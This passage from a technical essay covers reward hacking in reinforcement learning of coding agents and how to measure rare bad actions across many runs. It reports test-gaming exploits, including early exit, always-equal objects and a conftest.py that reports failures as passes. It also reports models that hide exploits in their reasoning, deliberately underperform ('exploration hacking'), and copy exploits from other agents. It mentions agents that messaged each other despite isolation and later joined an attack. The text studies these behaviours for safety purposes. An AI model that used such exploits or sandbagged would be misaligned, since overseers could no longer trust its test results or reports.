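Increasing the number of rollouts per problem could bring that step forward. Deng and colleagues used between 16 and 64 rollouts for each of 16 problems. For an exploit with a 0.1% rate, going from 16 to 64 would raise the chance of finding it in a batch from 23% to 64%. But a model that gamed more often before training didn't always reach the halfway point sooner, so the starting rate alone is a poor predictor. Chance also matters. When they used five runs to predict the typical takeover time in five other runs with identical settings, the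 prediction was off by 24% on average.

The order of the problems strongly affected when the exploit took over. It took over sooner when the easy problems came first than in many other orders, possibly because this left until last the hard problems, where few honest solutions competed with the exploit. Deng and colleagues built a simulator that predicts how exploits spread from one problem to another, and used it to choose four better orders. In real training, these delayed the takeover by 97% on average compared with four ordinary orders. The rate of honest solutions before the takeover was also slightly higher.

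### How entropy collapse can make an exploit permanent

As training makes rewarded behaviour more likely, the model explores less. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, found that entropy dropped sharply early in training whenever nothing counteracted it. According to a June 2025 summary of the paper, which covers 11 models, entropy had fallen by 73% after 200 steps, about a twelfth of the training. By then the models had already made 76% of their eventual gain in performance. Performance $R$ followed the formula

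$$R = -a\,e^{H} + b$$

where $a$ and $b$ are fitted constants. The formula implies a ceiling of $b - a$, which the model reaches when its entropy is zero and it has stopped exploring.

verl's *Recipe* (2025), the documentation for Cui and colleagues' code, explains the fall. Rewarding an action that is already likely reduces entropy, while rewarding a rare one increases it. In their experiments the first effect was consistently stronger. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* names three things that affect the speed of the fall: the limit on how far one update can change a token's probability, the number of updates made with old rollouts, and the variety of the training data. The same work (2025) also associates a larger fall with less accurate confidence in the model's answers.

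Entropy can rise and then fall as an agent learns an exploit. In a choice between two actions, it is 0.008 nats when the exploit has a probability of 0.1%, 0.69 at 50%, and 0.06 at 99%. Similarly, in Prime Intellect's word experiments, the hidden rewards within each group varied most within two steps of the point where the word appeared in half the outputs. A sudden rise in variety can therefore be a warning sign of an exploit. Low entropy is ambiguous, because an agent that repairs the code 99% of the time has the same entropy as one that edits the test 99% of the time.

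Once the model uses the exploit in 99% of rollouts, a group of 16 has an 85% chance of containing only exploits. All the rewards in such a group are equal, and *Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck and colleagues, 2026) notes that equal rewards give GRPO no learning signal. Even a group that includes an honest repair won't steer the model away from the exploit if both behaviours get full reward.

Developers have several ways to slow the collapse. Cui and colleagues restricted updates for the tokens that contributed most to it. For a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, one version of this method raised the average score on seven mathematics benchmarks from 45.8 to 52.2. Entropy can also rise too far. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that a search agent's entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 steps in one run, and that entropy exploded in a later version. Neither source measured specification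 gaming.

### Supplying the exploit in advance

Some agents find exploits without any hint. *Agent Lightning v1.0* (2026) describes a coding agent that learned to look up the correct fix in the project's version history, or to download the finished source code. But EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* reports that Qwen models learned to game coding tasks very slowly unless researchers asked them to look for exploits. Most of the Countdown-Code models didn't learn to cheat from reinforcement learning alone.

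Researchers who want to study the consequences therefore often tell the model about an exploit first. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic did this in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, published in November 2025. In one setting, the prompt described the exploits. In the other, the model learned about them from synthetic documents, such as invented news articles and blog posts, before reinforcement learning began. The model then trained on coding tasks that were vulnerable to three exploits:

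- It could end the test program early with a signal that reported success.
- It could return an object that counted as equal to anything, so that every comparison passed.
- It could add a configuration file, conftest.py, that made the testing software report failures as passes.

Models that learned to use the exploits also behaved badly on unrelated tests, an effect known as emergent misalignment.

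In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) repeated the experiment with open models at the UK AI Security Institute. They trained two Olmo models and two GPT-OSS models on about 70,000 synthetic documents they had written. All four models learned about the exploits from the documents but mostly didn't become more inclined to cheat. After reinforcement learning, both Olmo models cheated reliably and neither GPT-OSS model did. When the prompt also described the exploits, all four learned to cheat, despite an instruction in the prompt not to.

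That difference fits the idea that a model must try an exploit before training can reward it. Knowledge from the documents may not have been enough to make the GPT-OSS models try one, while a description in the prompt was. But the GPT-OSS models, unlike the Olmo models, had already been through OpenAI's own training, which could also explain the difference.

The wider misbehaviour was less consistent than the cheating. One Olmo model trained on the documents framed a colleague 65% of the time in one test, but its rates of misbehaviour on the other reported tests were between 2.5% and 5.5%. In one of the Olmo models, training on the documents increased misaligned behaviour before any reinforcement learning, which MacDiarmid and colleagues had not found.

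*Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues, 2026) used the same three exploits with four other open models. Each model trained for 500 GRPO steps on 1,461 hard programming-contest problems, with rewards from a vulnerable test program. A strict program, which did not affect the reward, ran each solution directly and compared its output with the correct answer. A solution counted as a confirmed exploit only if it contained one of the three mechanisms, passed the vulnerable program and failed the strict one.

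When the prompt described the exploits, all four models learned to use them. Their pass rates rose under the vulnerable program and stayed near zero under the strict one. Forbidding the exploits delayed and reduced their use but didn't prevent it. All four also learned to cheat when they knew about the exploits only from synthetic documents:

| Model | Main exploit after training on documents | Exploits that the written reasoning hid or disguised |
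|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | Ending the test program early | nearly 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Ending the test program early | nearly 100% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | Changing the test configuration | about 30% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | Ending the test program early, later and less often | about 30% |

The models settled on different exploits although the documents had described all three. If each model happened to sample one exploit more often at first, training would have amplified that small lead, but other differences between the models could also explain the result. Training rewarded only passing tests and using the right format, so the models learned to hide their exploits without a direct incentive.

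### Whether rollout temperature or entropy changes gaming

These experiments don't show whether a lower training temperature would have prevented the exploits. A direct test would train the same model on the same vulnerable tasks at several rollout temperatures and count how often it gamed them. Deng and colleagues had a suitable set-up but kept the temperature at 0.7 in all 325 runs. Khalifa and colleagues changed the temperature only after training.

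The closest test of temperature is *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026), which trained models with a reward based on their own token entropy instead of on test results. The model exploited this reward in the same way at rollout temperatures of 0.8, 1.0 and 1.2, by collapsing to short answers. Changing the number of rollouts altered the form of the collapse. The reward was badly flawed and easier to exploit than a test suite, so moderate changes in temperature may not be as ineffective when the reward is based on tests.

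Raising the rollout temperature may not preserve exploration. *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (2025) reports that a higher temperature often fails to prevent entropy collapse because it makes the model learn disproportionately from tokens where it was already uncertain.

Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, varied the entropy bonus and measured gaming. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters to play simple grid games in which the agent sees one reward and a second, hidden score measures what the designer intended. In Boat Race, the agent should complete laps, but it earns points for crossing arrows in the right direction. The models learned to step back and forth over a single arrow. The 7- and 14-billion-parameter models earned about 22 visible points and almost no hidden ones, while completing laps would have earned about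 50.

An entropy bonus with a coefficient of 0.01 didn't stop the models from learning the exploits, and a coefficient of 0.1 made their output incoherent. Çağatan and Zhao argue that randomness in individual tokens rarely adds up to a sustained attempt at a different strategy, such as going all the way around the track. In another game, a prompt that encouraged exploration only delayed the exploit. Training compared only four rollouts at a time, and larger groups might have found the honest strategy. The study also tested only these two coefficients for the bonus.

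One of their games has a hazard like the cliff. The agent must reach a goal on an island without stepping into the water, and it loses a point for every move. The smaller models learned to walk straight into the water, because dying early lost them fewer points than wandering without finding the goal. In cliff walking, a fall sends the agent back to the start, so it can't save points by falling.

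### The theory of safe exploration

Exploration is hardest to make safe when the agent can't undo its mistakes. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) lists safe exploration as one of five practical research problems. Its example is a cleaning robot that should experiment with ways of mopping but never put a wet mop in an electrical outlet. The remedies it discusses include exploring in simulation, learning from human demonstrations and staying in situations from which the agent can recover.

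Much of the theory of reinforcement learning avoids the problem by assuming that the agent can always get back to any earlier situation. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, asked what happens without that assumption. They studied agents with a very strong guarantee, called strong asymptotic optimality. Let $V^*$ be the best expected future reward available from the agent's current position, and $V^\pi$ the expected reward from what it actually does. The guarantee is that in every environment that a computer could simulate, with probability 1,

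$$V^* - V^\pi \to 0$$

as time goes on. To meet it, the agent can never stop exploring, because a sequence of actions that did nothing useful before might start to pay off. Cohen and colleagues prove that for any event, the agent will either cause it to happen or eventually lose the ability to cause it. If the event is the agent's own destruction, then the agent is eventually either destroyed or, in their terms, incapacitated. For an advanced agent in the real world, having no way left to destroy itself would mean having very limited powers.

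The proof assumes that the agent can't reach a state where it would get nearly the maximum reward forever, since it could then safely stop exploring. The definition of optimality is also weaker than it sounds, because an agent that has fallen into a trap still counts as optimal if it does the best it can from there.

Ordinary epsilon-greedy exploration doesn't provide this guarantee. If ε shrinks as $1/t$, for example, the agent may never learn about an opportunity that appears only at exponentially growing intervals. The theorem therefore doesn't predict that every exploring agent will destroy itself. It also matters little for a coding agent in a well-sealed sandbox, where the files are restored after each rollout. It matters more for an agent that keeps learning in live systems, where a deleted database may be impossible to recover.

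Cohen and colleagues' alternative is Mentee, an agent that leaves exploration to a mentor, such as a human expert. It is more likely to hand over control when it expects to learn a lot from watching the mentor. Over time, it performs at least as well as the mentor and hands over control less often. However, it gives up the guarantee of finding the best possible strategy, and it is only as safe as the mentor's exploration.

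### When a model explores too little

Restricting exploration can also keep an agent from finding honest solutions. Suppose that on a hard bug an agent makes a proper repair in 0.1% of rollouts, edits the test in 1% and fails in the rest, and treat each rollout as a single choice among these three outcomes. At temperature 1, a batch of 1,024 rollouts almost certainly contains the exploit and has a 64% chance of containing a repair. At 0.5, the chance falls to 10% for the exploit and 0.1% for the repair. The lower temperature delays the exploit, but it raises the odds that the agent finds the exploit before the repair from 10:1 to 100:1.

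A model could also restrict its own exploration on purpose. Jang and colleagues call this exploration hacking, which they define as strategically changing what the model tries during training to influence the result. For example, a model that didn't want developers to discover a dangerous ability could leave it unused in every rollout, so training would never have a success to reward.

To find out whether this could work, researchers trained versions of Qwen3-14B to underperform, then used reinforcement learning to try to recover the ability. One version deliberately gave wrong answers to four-way multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, and reinforcement learning raised its accuracy from 25% to over 50%. Another version always tried to pick the shortest answer, and its accuracy stayed flat, even though it followed its rule only 80% of the time, compared with 95% for the first.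 A model that follows a fixed rule varies its answers less than one that picks among several wrong answers, so training has less to compare. Larger groups of rollouts didn't change the result.

In a more realistic experiment, the model wrote faulty code only when a program mentioned a tool that researchers often use for safety evaluations. It passed about 65% of the tests without that trigger and 20% with it. The strongly trained version kept its low score throughout reinforcement learning. Its text was also more varied than the original model's, both within and between rollouts. A developer who measured only word variety would therefore have seen no sign that it was avoiding good solutions.

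Jang and colleagues detected these models by having another model review their answers, and recovered the hidden ability by training them on examples of good answers. When the models had a search tool, ten steps of this training raised accuracy on the biology questions from 80% to 98%. The training doesn't depend on the model's exploration, but it requires good examples.

These models underperformed because researchers had trained them to. Jang and colleagues also tested leading models without that training, and found that some reasoned explicitly about suppressing their exploration when they had enough information about their training. They did so more often when they found this information in their environment than when the prompt supplied it. The models were less inclined to act on such plans than to reason about them.

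## How to measure rare actions across many runs

An agent that tampers with a test in one run out of a thousand will almost always look honest in a single run. Whether it tampers depends on which tokens are sampled, so a tester has to repeat the run many times to learn how often it happens, and rarer behaviour takes more runs to measure.

### What a clean test rules out

Suppose an agent has probability $p$ of editing the test in each run, and the runs are independent. The chance that $n$ runs are all clean is $(1-p)^n$. The highest rate that would still leave a 5% chance of a clean result is the solution of

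$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad \text{which gives } p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and $3/n$ is a 95% upper bound on the rate.

| Clean runs | Highest rate still plausible | Bad runs at that rate in a million deployments |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 30,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 300 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

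An agent that takes a bad action in 0.1% of runs has about a 90% chance of completing a 100-run test without taking one. Over a million deployed runs, it would have about 1,000 bad runs.

The rule of three can mislead a tester who repeats a small number of tasks, because repeated runs don't measure how the agent's behavior differs between tasks. The agent described earlier cheats 80% of the time on one task in forty and never on the rest, for an average of 2%. If a tester picks ten tasks at random and runs each 100 times, there is a 78% chance that none of the ten is a dangerous one. In that case all 1,000 runs would be clean, and the tester would conclude that the rate is below 0.3%. One run on each of 1,000 different tasks would turn up about 20 cases of cheating.

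Comparing two settings takes even more runs. If lowering the temperature halved an exploit rate from 1% to 0.5%, a tester would need about 4,700 independent runs at each temperature for an 80% chance of detecting the drop. Needing so many runs may be one reason why few studies have measured how temperature affects agents' exploits.

Even ordinary success rates are noisy. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) reports that single-run scores varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points across 60,000 attempts at SWE-bench Verified issues. Bjarnason and colleagues ran those attempts. According to *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), they calculated that it takes about 9 runs of the 500-issue benchmark to detect a two-point gain and about 36, four times as many, to detect a one-point gain.

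### Why tests at temperature 0 mislead

Testing at temperature 0 can miss exploits that occur at higher temperatures, although its results are easier to reproduce. Suppose that on every task an agent has a 10% chance of choosing an exploit at temperature 1 and a 90% chance of choosing a repair. At temperature 0, decoding is greedy and the agent always chooses the repair, so a test on 1,000 tasks would find no exploits. Users running the agent at temperature 1 would get about 100 exploits on the same tasks. The 0.3% upper bound from the greedy test would be correct for temperature 0 but not for the temperature those users run.

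Repeating the greedy test adds little information. Ten runs count as only one observation if they all make the same choices.

Long agent runs are a partial exception, because rounding can make two greedy runs diverge. Bjarnason and colleagues found that greedy decoding never reduced the spread between repeated benchmark scores and sometimes increased it. For an agent built on Qwen3-32B, the spread was 0.7% at temperature 0.6 and 1.2% at temperature 0. Repeated greedy runs still aren't a fair sample of what the agent would do at temperature 1, because rounding mostly affects the choice between tokens that are nearly tied.

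Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, sent each of 313 harmful requests to five small open models, once under greedy decoding and then 10,000 times at temperature 1.

| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
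| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The comparison changes both the temperature and the number of answers, so it doesn't show that a single answer at temperature 1 is more dangerous than a greedy one. A request with only a 0.01% chance of a harmful answer has a 63% chance of producing one in 10,000 tries. By the same arithmetic, a judge that wrongly flagged one in 10,000 harmless answers would put 63% of requests in the last column even if every answer were harmless. Olmo's 17.9% suggests that the judge made fewer mistakes than that, at least on Olmo's answers. The table does show how much a greedy test can miss. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B were level on the greedy test, but repeated sampling produced harmful answers to noticeably more requests for Llama.

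A greedy run takes little compute and reveals a bad action that is already the model's top choice, as with the Countdown-Code model that cheated on 96.3% of puzzles. To measure rarer actions, the tester should copy the deployed settings, including the truncation rule, instructions, tools and the way the product picks among attempts. If the product returns the best of ten attempts, an exploit that appears in 0.1% of attempts can reach users almost 1% of the time, so a test of single attempts would understate the risk about tenfold.

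### How often a refusal changes

In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2026) measured how reliably one answer shows how a model responds to a harmful prompt. Larsen gave 876 harmful prompts to four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, and sampled 20 answers per prompt from each model, using five random seeds at each of four temperatures. A language model labelled each of the 70,080 answers as a refusal, partial help or full compliance. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of prompts got more than one label across the 20 answers.

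The share of prompts whose label changed among the five seeds at a single temperature was lower, and mostly rose with temperature:

| Temperature | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Qwen 3 8B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.1% | 9.2% | 12.0% | 4.9% |
| 0.3 | 12.7% | 15.4% | 17.6% | 9.9% |
| 0.7 | 17.2% | 20.1% | 18.6% | 11.3% |
| 1 | 23.6% | 22.8% | 18.4% | 12.6% |

Repeated greedy answers can look like separate observations when they aren't. Across five greedy answers per prompt, Qwen 2.5's wording varied on 82.4% of prompts, but the label for its decision changed on only 9.2%.

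Some of the label changes come from the judge. Of the 154 Qwen 2.5 prompts with five identical greedy answers, the judge still gave mixed labels to 9. The three-way labels also make the models look less stable than a safe-or-unsafe score would. When Larsen counted partial help as refusal, the average share of prompts whose labels varied across all 20 answers fell from 24.9% to 11.4%.

Stable decisions aren't necessarily safe, since a model that complied with every harmful request would be perfectly stable. Compliance was lowest, at 3.0%, at temperature 1, where decisions were least stable. Larsen suggests that some high-temperature answers may have been too incoherent to help.

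To measure the error of single-shot tests, Larsen drew smaller samples from Llama 3.1 8B's answers and compared each sample's majority label with the full set's. A single answer matched the majority 92.5% of the time when temperatures were pooled. At a fixed temperature, it matched 98.7% of the time under greedy decoding and 90.3% at temperature 1. Larsen therefore recommends one sample for greedy decoding, three at low temperatures, more than three at higher temperatures, and ten when pooling temperatures. At the higher temperatures, three samples reach only about 95% agreement.

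These numbers are suitable for finding out what a model usually does, and are far too small for rare behaviour. The 98.7% means that one greedy answer predicts other greedy answers, which is no help if users run the model at temperature 1. And a prompt that gets full compliance 10% of the time has "refuse" as its majority label, so a sample of three refusals would count as correct. Three clean samples are compatible with a compliance rate as high as 63%, and ten with a rate of 26%. (The rule of three is too rough for samples this small, so these figures come from the exact equation.)

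Extra samples are most useful on borderline requests. For Llama, fewer than 16 of the 20 labels agreed on 89% of the 112 copyright-related prompts, but at least 16 agreed on all 15 self-harm prompts. A coding agent may face similar borderline cases, such as when it has some reason to change a test that looks wrong.

### Estimating a rate too rare to wait for

Brute-force sampling requires a great many answers to measure a behaviour that occurs once in 10,000. Angell and colleagues reduce the number needed with importance sampling, which draws answers from a model that shows the behaviour more often and then corrects for the difference between that model and the one being tested.

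1. Average the original model's internal activity over unsafe examples and over safe ones, and subtract the second average from the first.
2. Add some of that difference to the model's activity while it writes, which makes harmful answers more likely.
3. Keep this altered model close to the original, by blending the two models' token probabilities or by letting the altered one write only the first few tokens.
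4. Sample $k$ answers, and weight each harmful one by how much less likely the original model was to write it.

If $p(x)$ is the original model's probability of writing answer $x$, $q(x)$ is the altered model's, and $h(x)$ is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 for any other, the estimated rate is

$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\,h(x_i)$$

Suppose the original model gives a harmful answer 0.01% of the time and the altered one 50% of the time. About 250 of 500 answers sampled from the altered model will be harmful, each with an average weight of 0.0002. These weights add up to 0.05, and dividing by 500 gives the original model's rate of 0.01%. Sampling 500 answers from the original model would probably have produced no harmful ones.

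In the experiments, this method matched brute-force estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. But harmless-looking changes in wording could shift a request's risk by several orders of magnitude, so a precise estimate for one request may be a poor guide to the risk of a reworded version.

The method would be harder to use on an agent. It requires access to the model's internals and token probabilities, which companies seldom give users of their commercial models. For a long trajectory, it also multiplies together thousands of token probability ratios, so a few runs could dominate the average.

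### Forecasting from a small test

A builder also needs to know about tasks that nobody has tested. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use the requests that came closest to failing in a small test to predict how likely the worst request in a large deployment is to fail. They define a request's elicitation probability as the chance that a sampled answer shows the behaviour being studied. This probability can be measurable even if the model would nearly always refuse the request.

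The method takes the ten highest elicitation probabilities in the test, converts each probability $p$ to the score $-\ln(-\ln p)$, and plots the scores against the logarithm of how rare such a request is. It then fits a straight line and extends it. If $Q(n)$ is the elicitation probability that one request in $n$ reaches, a straight line means that

$$-\ln Q(n) = K\,n^{-d}$$

where the data determine the constants $K$ and $d$. For example, suppose one request in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least one in a million, and one in 1,000 has a probability of at least one in 10,000. The value of $-\ln Q$ has fallen by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2, and the forecast is that it falls by another third with each further factor of ten. One request in 10,000 would then reach 0.2%, one in 100,000 would reach 1.7%, and one in a million 6.5%. The test might not have produced a single bad answer.

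To check such forecasts, Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 requests for help with dangerous substances and used small sets of them to predict the highest elicitation probability in larger sets. When they predicted from 900 requests to 90,000, 86% of forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the combinations of set sizes they tried, some starting from as few as 100 requests, 72% of forecasts were that close. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

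They also tested whether Claude 3.5 Sonnet would choose bad options, such as avoiding shutdown, in multiple-choice questions under many different instructions from imaginary app developers. Forecasts of the highest probability of a bad choice were off by 5 percentage points on average. In the cases that matter most, where no instruction in the small test had pushed the probability above 50%, the error was 14 points. Answers to multiple-choice questions may differ from what an agent does when it can act.

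Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, allows three broad shapes for the tail of a distribution, and the forecasts assume the one that gives a straight line. That line is fitted to ten data points, so it is sensitive to chance. The forecasts also assume that the test requests come from the same source as the real ones, which fails if attackers adapt or users find new uses for the model. Most of the experiments measured the probability of one particular harmful text, which a program can calculate without sampling, although a smaller experiment with sampled answers also gave accurate forecasts.

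For a coding agent, each bug would replace a request, and its elicitation probability would be the share of repeated runs in which the agent tampers with the tests. Running the agent 100 times on each of 1,000 bugs takes 100,000 runs, and most bugs with a tampering rate well below 1% would still show no tampering. Jones and colleagues suggest saving effort by stopping early on cases unlikely to reach the top ten.

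### When one agent's discovery reaches the others

The calculations so far assume that runs are independent. But copies of the same agent tend to fail together because they share the same learned probabilities, and agents that exchange messages or code can also imitate one another.

Suppose 1,000 agents each have a 0.01% chance of discovering an exploit. If they work alone, there is a 9.5% chance that at least one cheats, and when one does, it is almost always the only one. If the discoverer posts the exploit where the others can read it, and they all adopt it, there is a 9.5% chance that all 1,000 cheat. Sharing raises the average cheating rate per agent from 0.01% to 9.5%, although no agent has become more likely to discover the exploit.

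For such a group, one trial is one run of the whole group. A tester who ran all 1,000 agents together 20 times would still have a 14% chance of seeing nothing go wrong. Under the rule of three, showing that fewer than 5% of group runs go wrong would take 60 group runs without a failure, or 60,000 agent runs.

Agents can communicate even when their developers intend to isolate them. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents in an OpenAI evaluation had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them later joined an attack on the company Hugging Face. By pooling what they learned, the agents reached milestones they could not have reached alone.

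Hu and colleagues ran a controlled study of how exploits spread between agents. As sources, they used two of the small models that had learned to cheat in their training experiments. They gave other agents, without that training, some of a source's passing solutions as examples and told them that these had passed the automated grader. The agents then wrote their own code for a different problem. The table shows how often selected agents produced a confirmed exploit when the source was Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, which usually cheated by changing the test configuration.

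| Receiving agent | 3 examples | 5 examples | 10 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 51.5% | 73.6% | 84.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69.1% | 73.0% | 76.5% |
| Qwen3-235B | 9.2% | 25.2% | 40.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 15.1% | 15.7% | 17.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.8% | 0.2% | 0.4% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0% | 0% | 0% |

When the source had gone through only one of the two training stages that produced the cheating, no receiving agent exceeded 2.1%. Testing each agent alone would therefore have missed nearly all of this behaviour. The other source, Gemma-3-12B, ended the test program early and had less influence, with a maximum rate of 28%. Hu and colleagues suggest that a configuration file looks like part of an ordinary, reusable test setup, while a bare exit command has no obvious connection to the problem.

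A model with a low rate in the table may still cheat under other conditions. GPT-5.5 rarely copied the exploit on its first attempt, but when that attempt failed and it received the error messages, it cheated during later attempts in 14.5% of cases with three examples and 24.9% with ten. Exploits also spread through a shared memory of past work and through written plans. When the planner was Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, which had learned to cheat, every other model that Hu and colleagues tested as a coder produced some exploits, compared with almost none when the planner had not learned to cheat.

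Whether an exploit keeps spreading after the source has left depends on a quantity much like the reproduction number of a disease. Suppose a small fraction $x$ of the passing solutions are exploits, and the next agent reads $k$ of them. Its chance of seeing an exploit is about $kx$. If it copies one exploit with probability $\theta$, and otherwise passes with probability $u$ when all its examples are clean, the fraction of exploits among its own passing solutions is about $Rx$, where

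$$R = \frac{k\theta}{u}$$

With five examples and a 10% chance of copying, $R$ is 0.6 on tasks that the agent passes 80% of the time, so the exploit dies out. On tasks that it passes only 20% of the time, $R$ is 2.5 and the exploit spreads, because there are fewer honest solutions to dilute it. Exploits dominated the accepted patches on hard bugs for the same reason.

Hu and colleagues estimated $R$ for the early-exit exploit in Gemini 3.1 Pro on hard tasks. $R$ was 3.4 (95% interval 1.4 to 6.3) when the copied code contained comments justifying the exploit, and below 1 when it didn't. In chains of six agents, each learning from the one before, such comments became more common and more persuasive, and the exploit became established. But the exploit declined when the researchers made just over half of the candidate solutions sound. The study had only three chains per condition and covered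 only the three exploits described earlier.

A builder can estimate $R$ without waiting for a rare discovery. The researchers gave the agent one exploit among four sound examples and counted how often it copied the exploit. They then gave it five sound examples and counted how often it passed. A value below 1 is only partly reassuring because it applies when exploits are still scarce. An agent that ignores one bad example in five may still copy the exploit when four of the five are bad.

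## Which settings builders can still choose

Builders can no longer change the temperature on most of the leading commercial models, so those who find that an agent tampers with tests too often cannot adjust it and measure again. They can still choose how long these models reason, how many attempts to draw, what the agent can modify, and what must happen before a change takes effect.

### Who controls the temperature

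OpenAI's GPT-5 reasoning models accepted only the default temperature of 1. A developer who tried to set GPT-5 nano's temperature to 0.1 posted the error message in *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, a thread on the company's forum. GPT-5.2 was a partial exception because it accepted temperature and top-p when reasoning effort was set to "none", according to another thread, *Request for Compatibility Matrix*.

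The GPT-6 family follows a similar rule. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove both settings from a request unless its reasoning effort is "none". GPT-6 Luna, a small model, offers that level, but GPT-6 Astra, the most capable model in the guide, does not, so builders can't change Astra's temperature. The guide predates the two models in OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, so anyone moving to those will need to check whether the rule still applies.

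Anthropic restricted these sampling settings with Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026. AI Beat (2026) reports that any non-default temperature, top-p or top-k returned an error. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide*, which covers its newest models, tells developers to omit all three and warns that some values return an error. AWS's *Claude Fable 5* gives exact limits for an earlier model in that line: temperature must be 1 or unset, top-p must be unset or at least 0.99 but below 1, and top-k is unavailable.

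Google had already advised developers to leave Gemini 3 at its default temperature. Developers can no longer change the temperature in Gemini 3.6 Flash, released in July 2026. Google Cloud's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* states that the service ignores custom values, and lists the defaults as a temperature of 1.0, a top-p of 0.95 and a top-k of 64. Google is applying the change to all later Gemini models, and future generations will return an error if developers set custom values.

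The companies give few reasons, and none of them is safety. According to AI Beat, Anthropic considers these settings a poor way to control a model's output and thinks prompting is more reliable. Google recommends that developers who want more deterministic output use a system instruction with explicit rules. An instruction can make one action much more likely, but the model still draws its tokens at random. If an instruction raised the chance of a proper repair from 90% to 99.9%, about one run in a thousand would still fail.

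A service that ignores a setting is riskier than one that rejects it. A builder who tested an agent at temperature 0 and then moved it to Gemini 3.6 Flash would be running it at temperature 1 without any warning. This can also happen through an intermediary such as OpenRouter, which passes requests on to many companies' models. It ignores the three settings for Claude Opus 4.7, although Anthropic's own service rejects them (OpenRouter, 2026).

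A fixed temperature prevents the mistake of testing at one temperature and deploying at another, but it also rules out greedy testing. In the earlier example, with 17 honest options at 5% each and an exploit at 15%, a single greedy run would reveal the exploit. At temperature 1, it takes 19 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it.

Builders who run open-weight models on their own servers keep the full set of controls, including the truncation rule and whether it comes before or after temperature. Roush and colleagues relied on this control to run agents at temperature 2. A company that hosts a model can still lock the settings. According to Moonshot AI's *Model Parameter Reference*, Kimi K2.6 has top-p fixed at 0.95 and gives only one answer per request, while the older K2 models allowed up to five.

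### Why effort is a different control

Instead of temperature, the providers offer a setting for how much a model reasons before it answers or acts. OpenAI and Anthropic call it effort, and Google calls it the thinking level. Anthropic's *What’s new in Claude Opus 5.5* describes effort as the control for thinking depth, response time and cost.

Temperature rescales the probabilities at each step but never changes which token ranks first. Effort changes how much text the model writes before it acts, and because that text becomes input for later steps, it can change the ranking. With more reasoning, an agent about to edit the February test might infer that the user wants a function that works in other years, or it might find an exploit it had missed. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues found that more reasoning often increased gaming.

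Low effort doesn't make an agent repeatable either. The model still samples every token of its reasoning, so two runs at the same effort level can produce different plans. Longer reasoning gives the runs more places to diverge.

The same level can also produce different behavior in different models. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 5.5 tends to think more per turn than Claude Opus 5 at the same level, and that the default level dropped from high in Opus 5 to medium in Opus 5.5. Anthropic also observed that Claude Fable 5.2, at the higher levels, started additional agents to review its work, which the previous version had not done on the same tasks. A builder who measured an exploit rate at "high" on one model therefore has to measure it again on the next.

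Both ends of the scale have drawbacks. Anthropic's *Best practices for using Claude Opus 4.7 with Claude Code* warns that the maximum level brings diminishing returns and makes overthinking more likely. For agents built on Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, Google recommends a medium or high level because the model may stop using its tools too early at lower levels.

### Changing the temperature from step to step

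With an open-weight model, a builder can use a different temperature at each step. A coding agent benefits from variety when it decides how to fix a bug, but not when it types a file path. The builder might have it write plans at temperature 1 and commands at 0.2. This is simplest when the agent plans and acts in separate requests, since the software can then set the temperature for each request.

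Lowering the temperature for commands reduces typing errors, but it doesn't correct a bad plan. If the agent has sampled a plan to change the expected value in the test from 29 to 28, a low temperature makes it carry out that plan more reliably.

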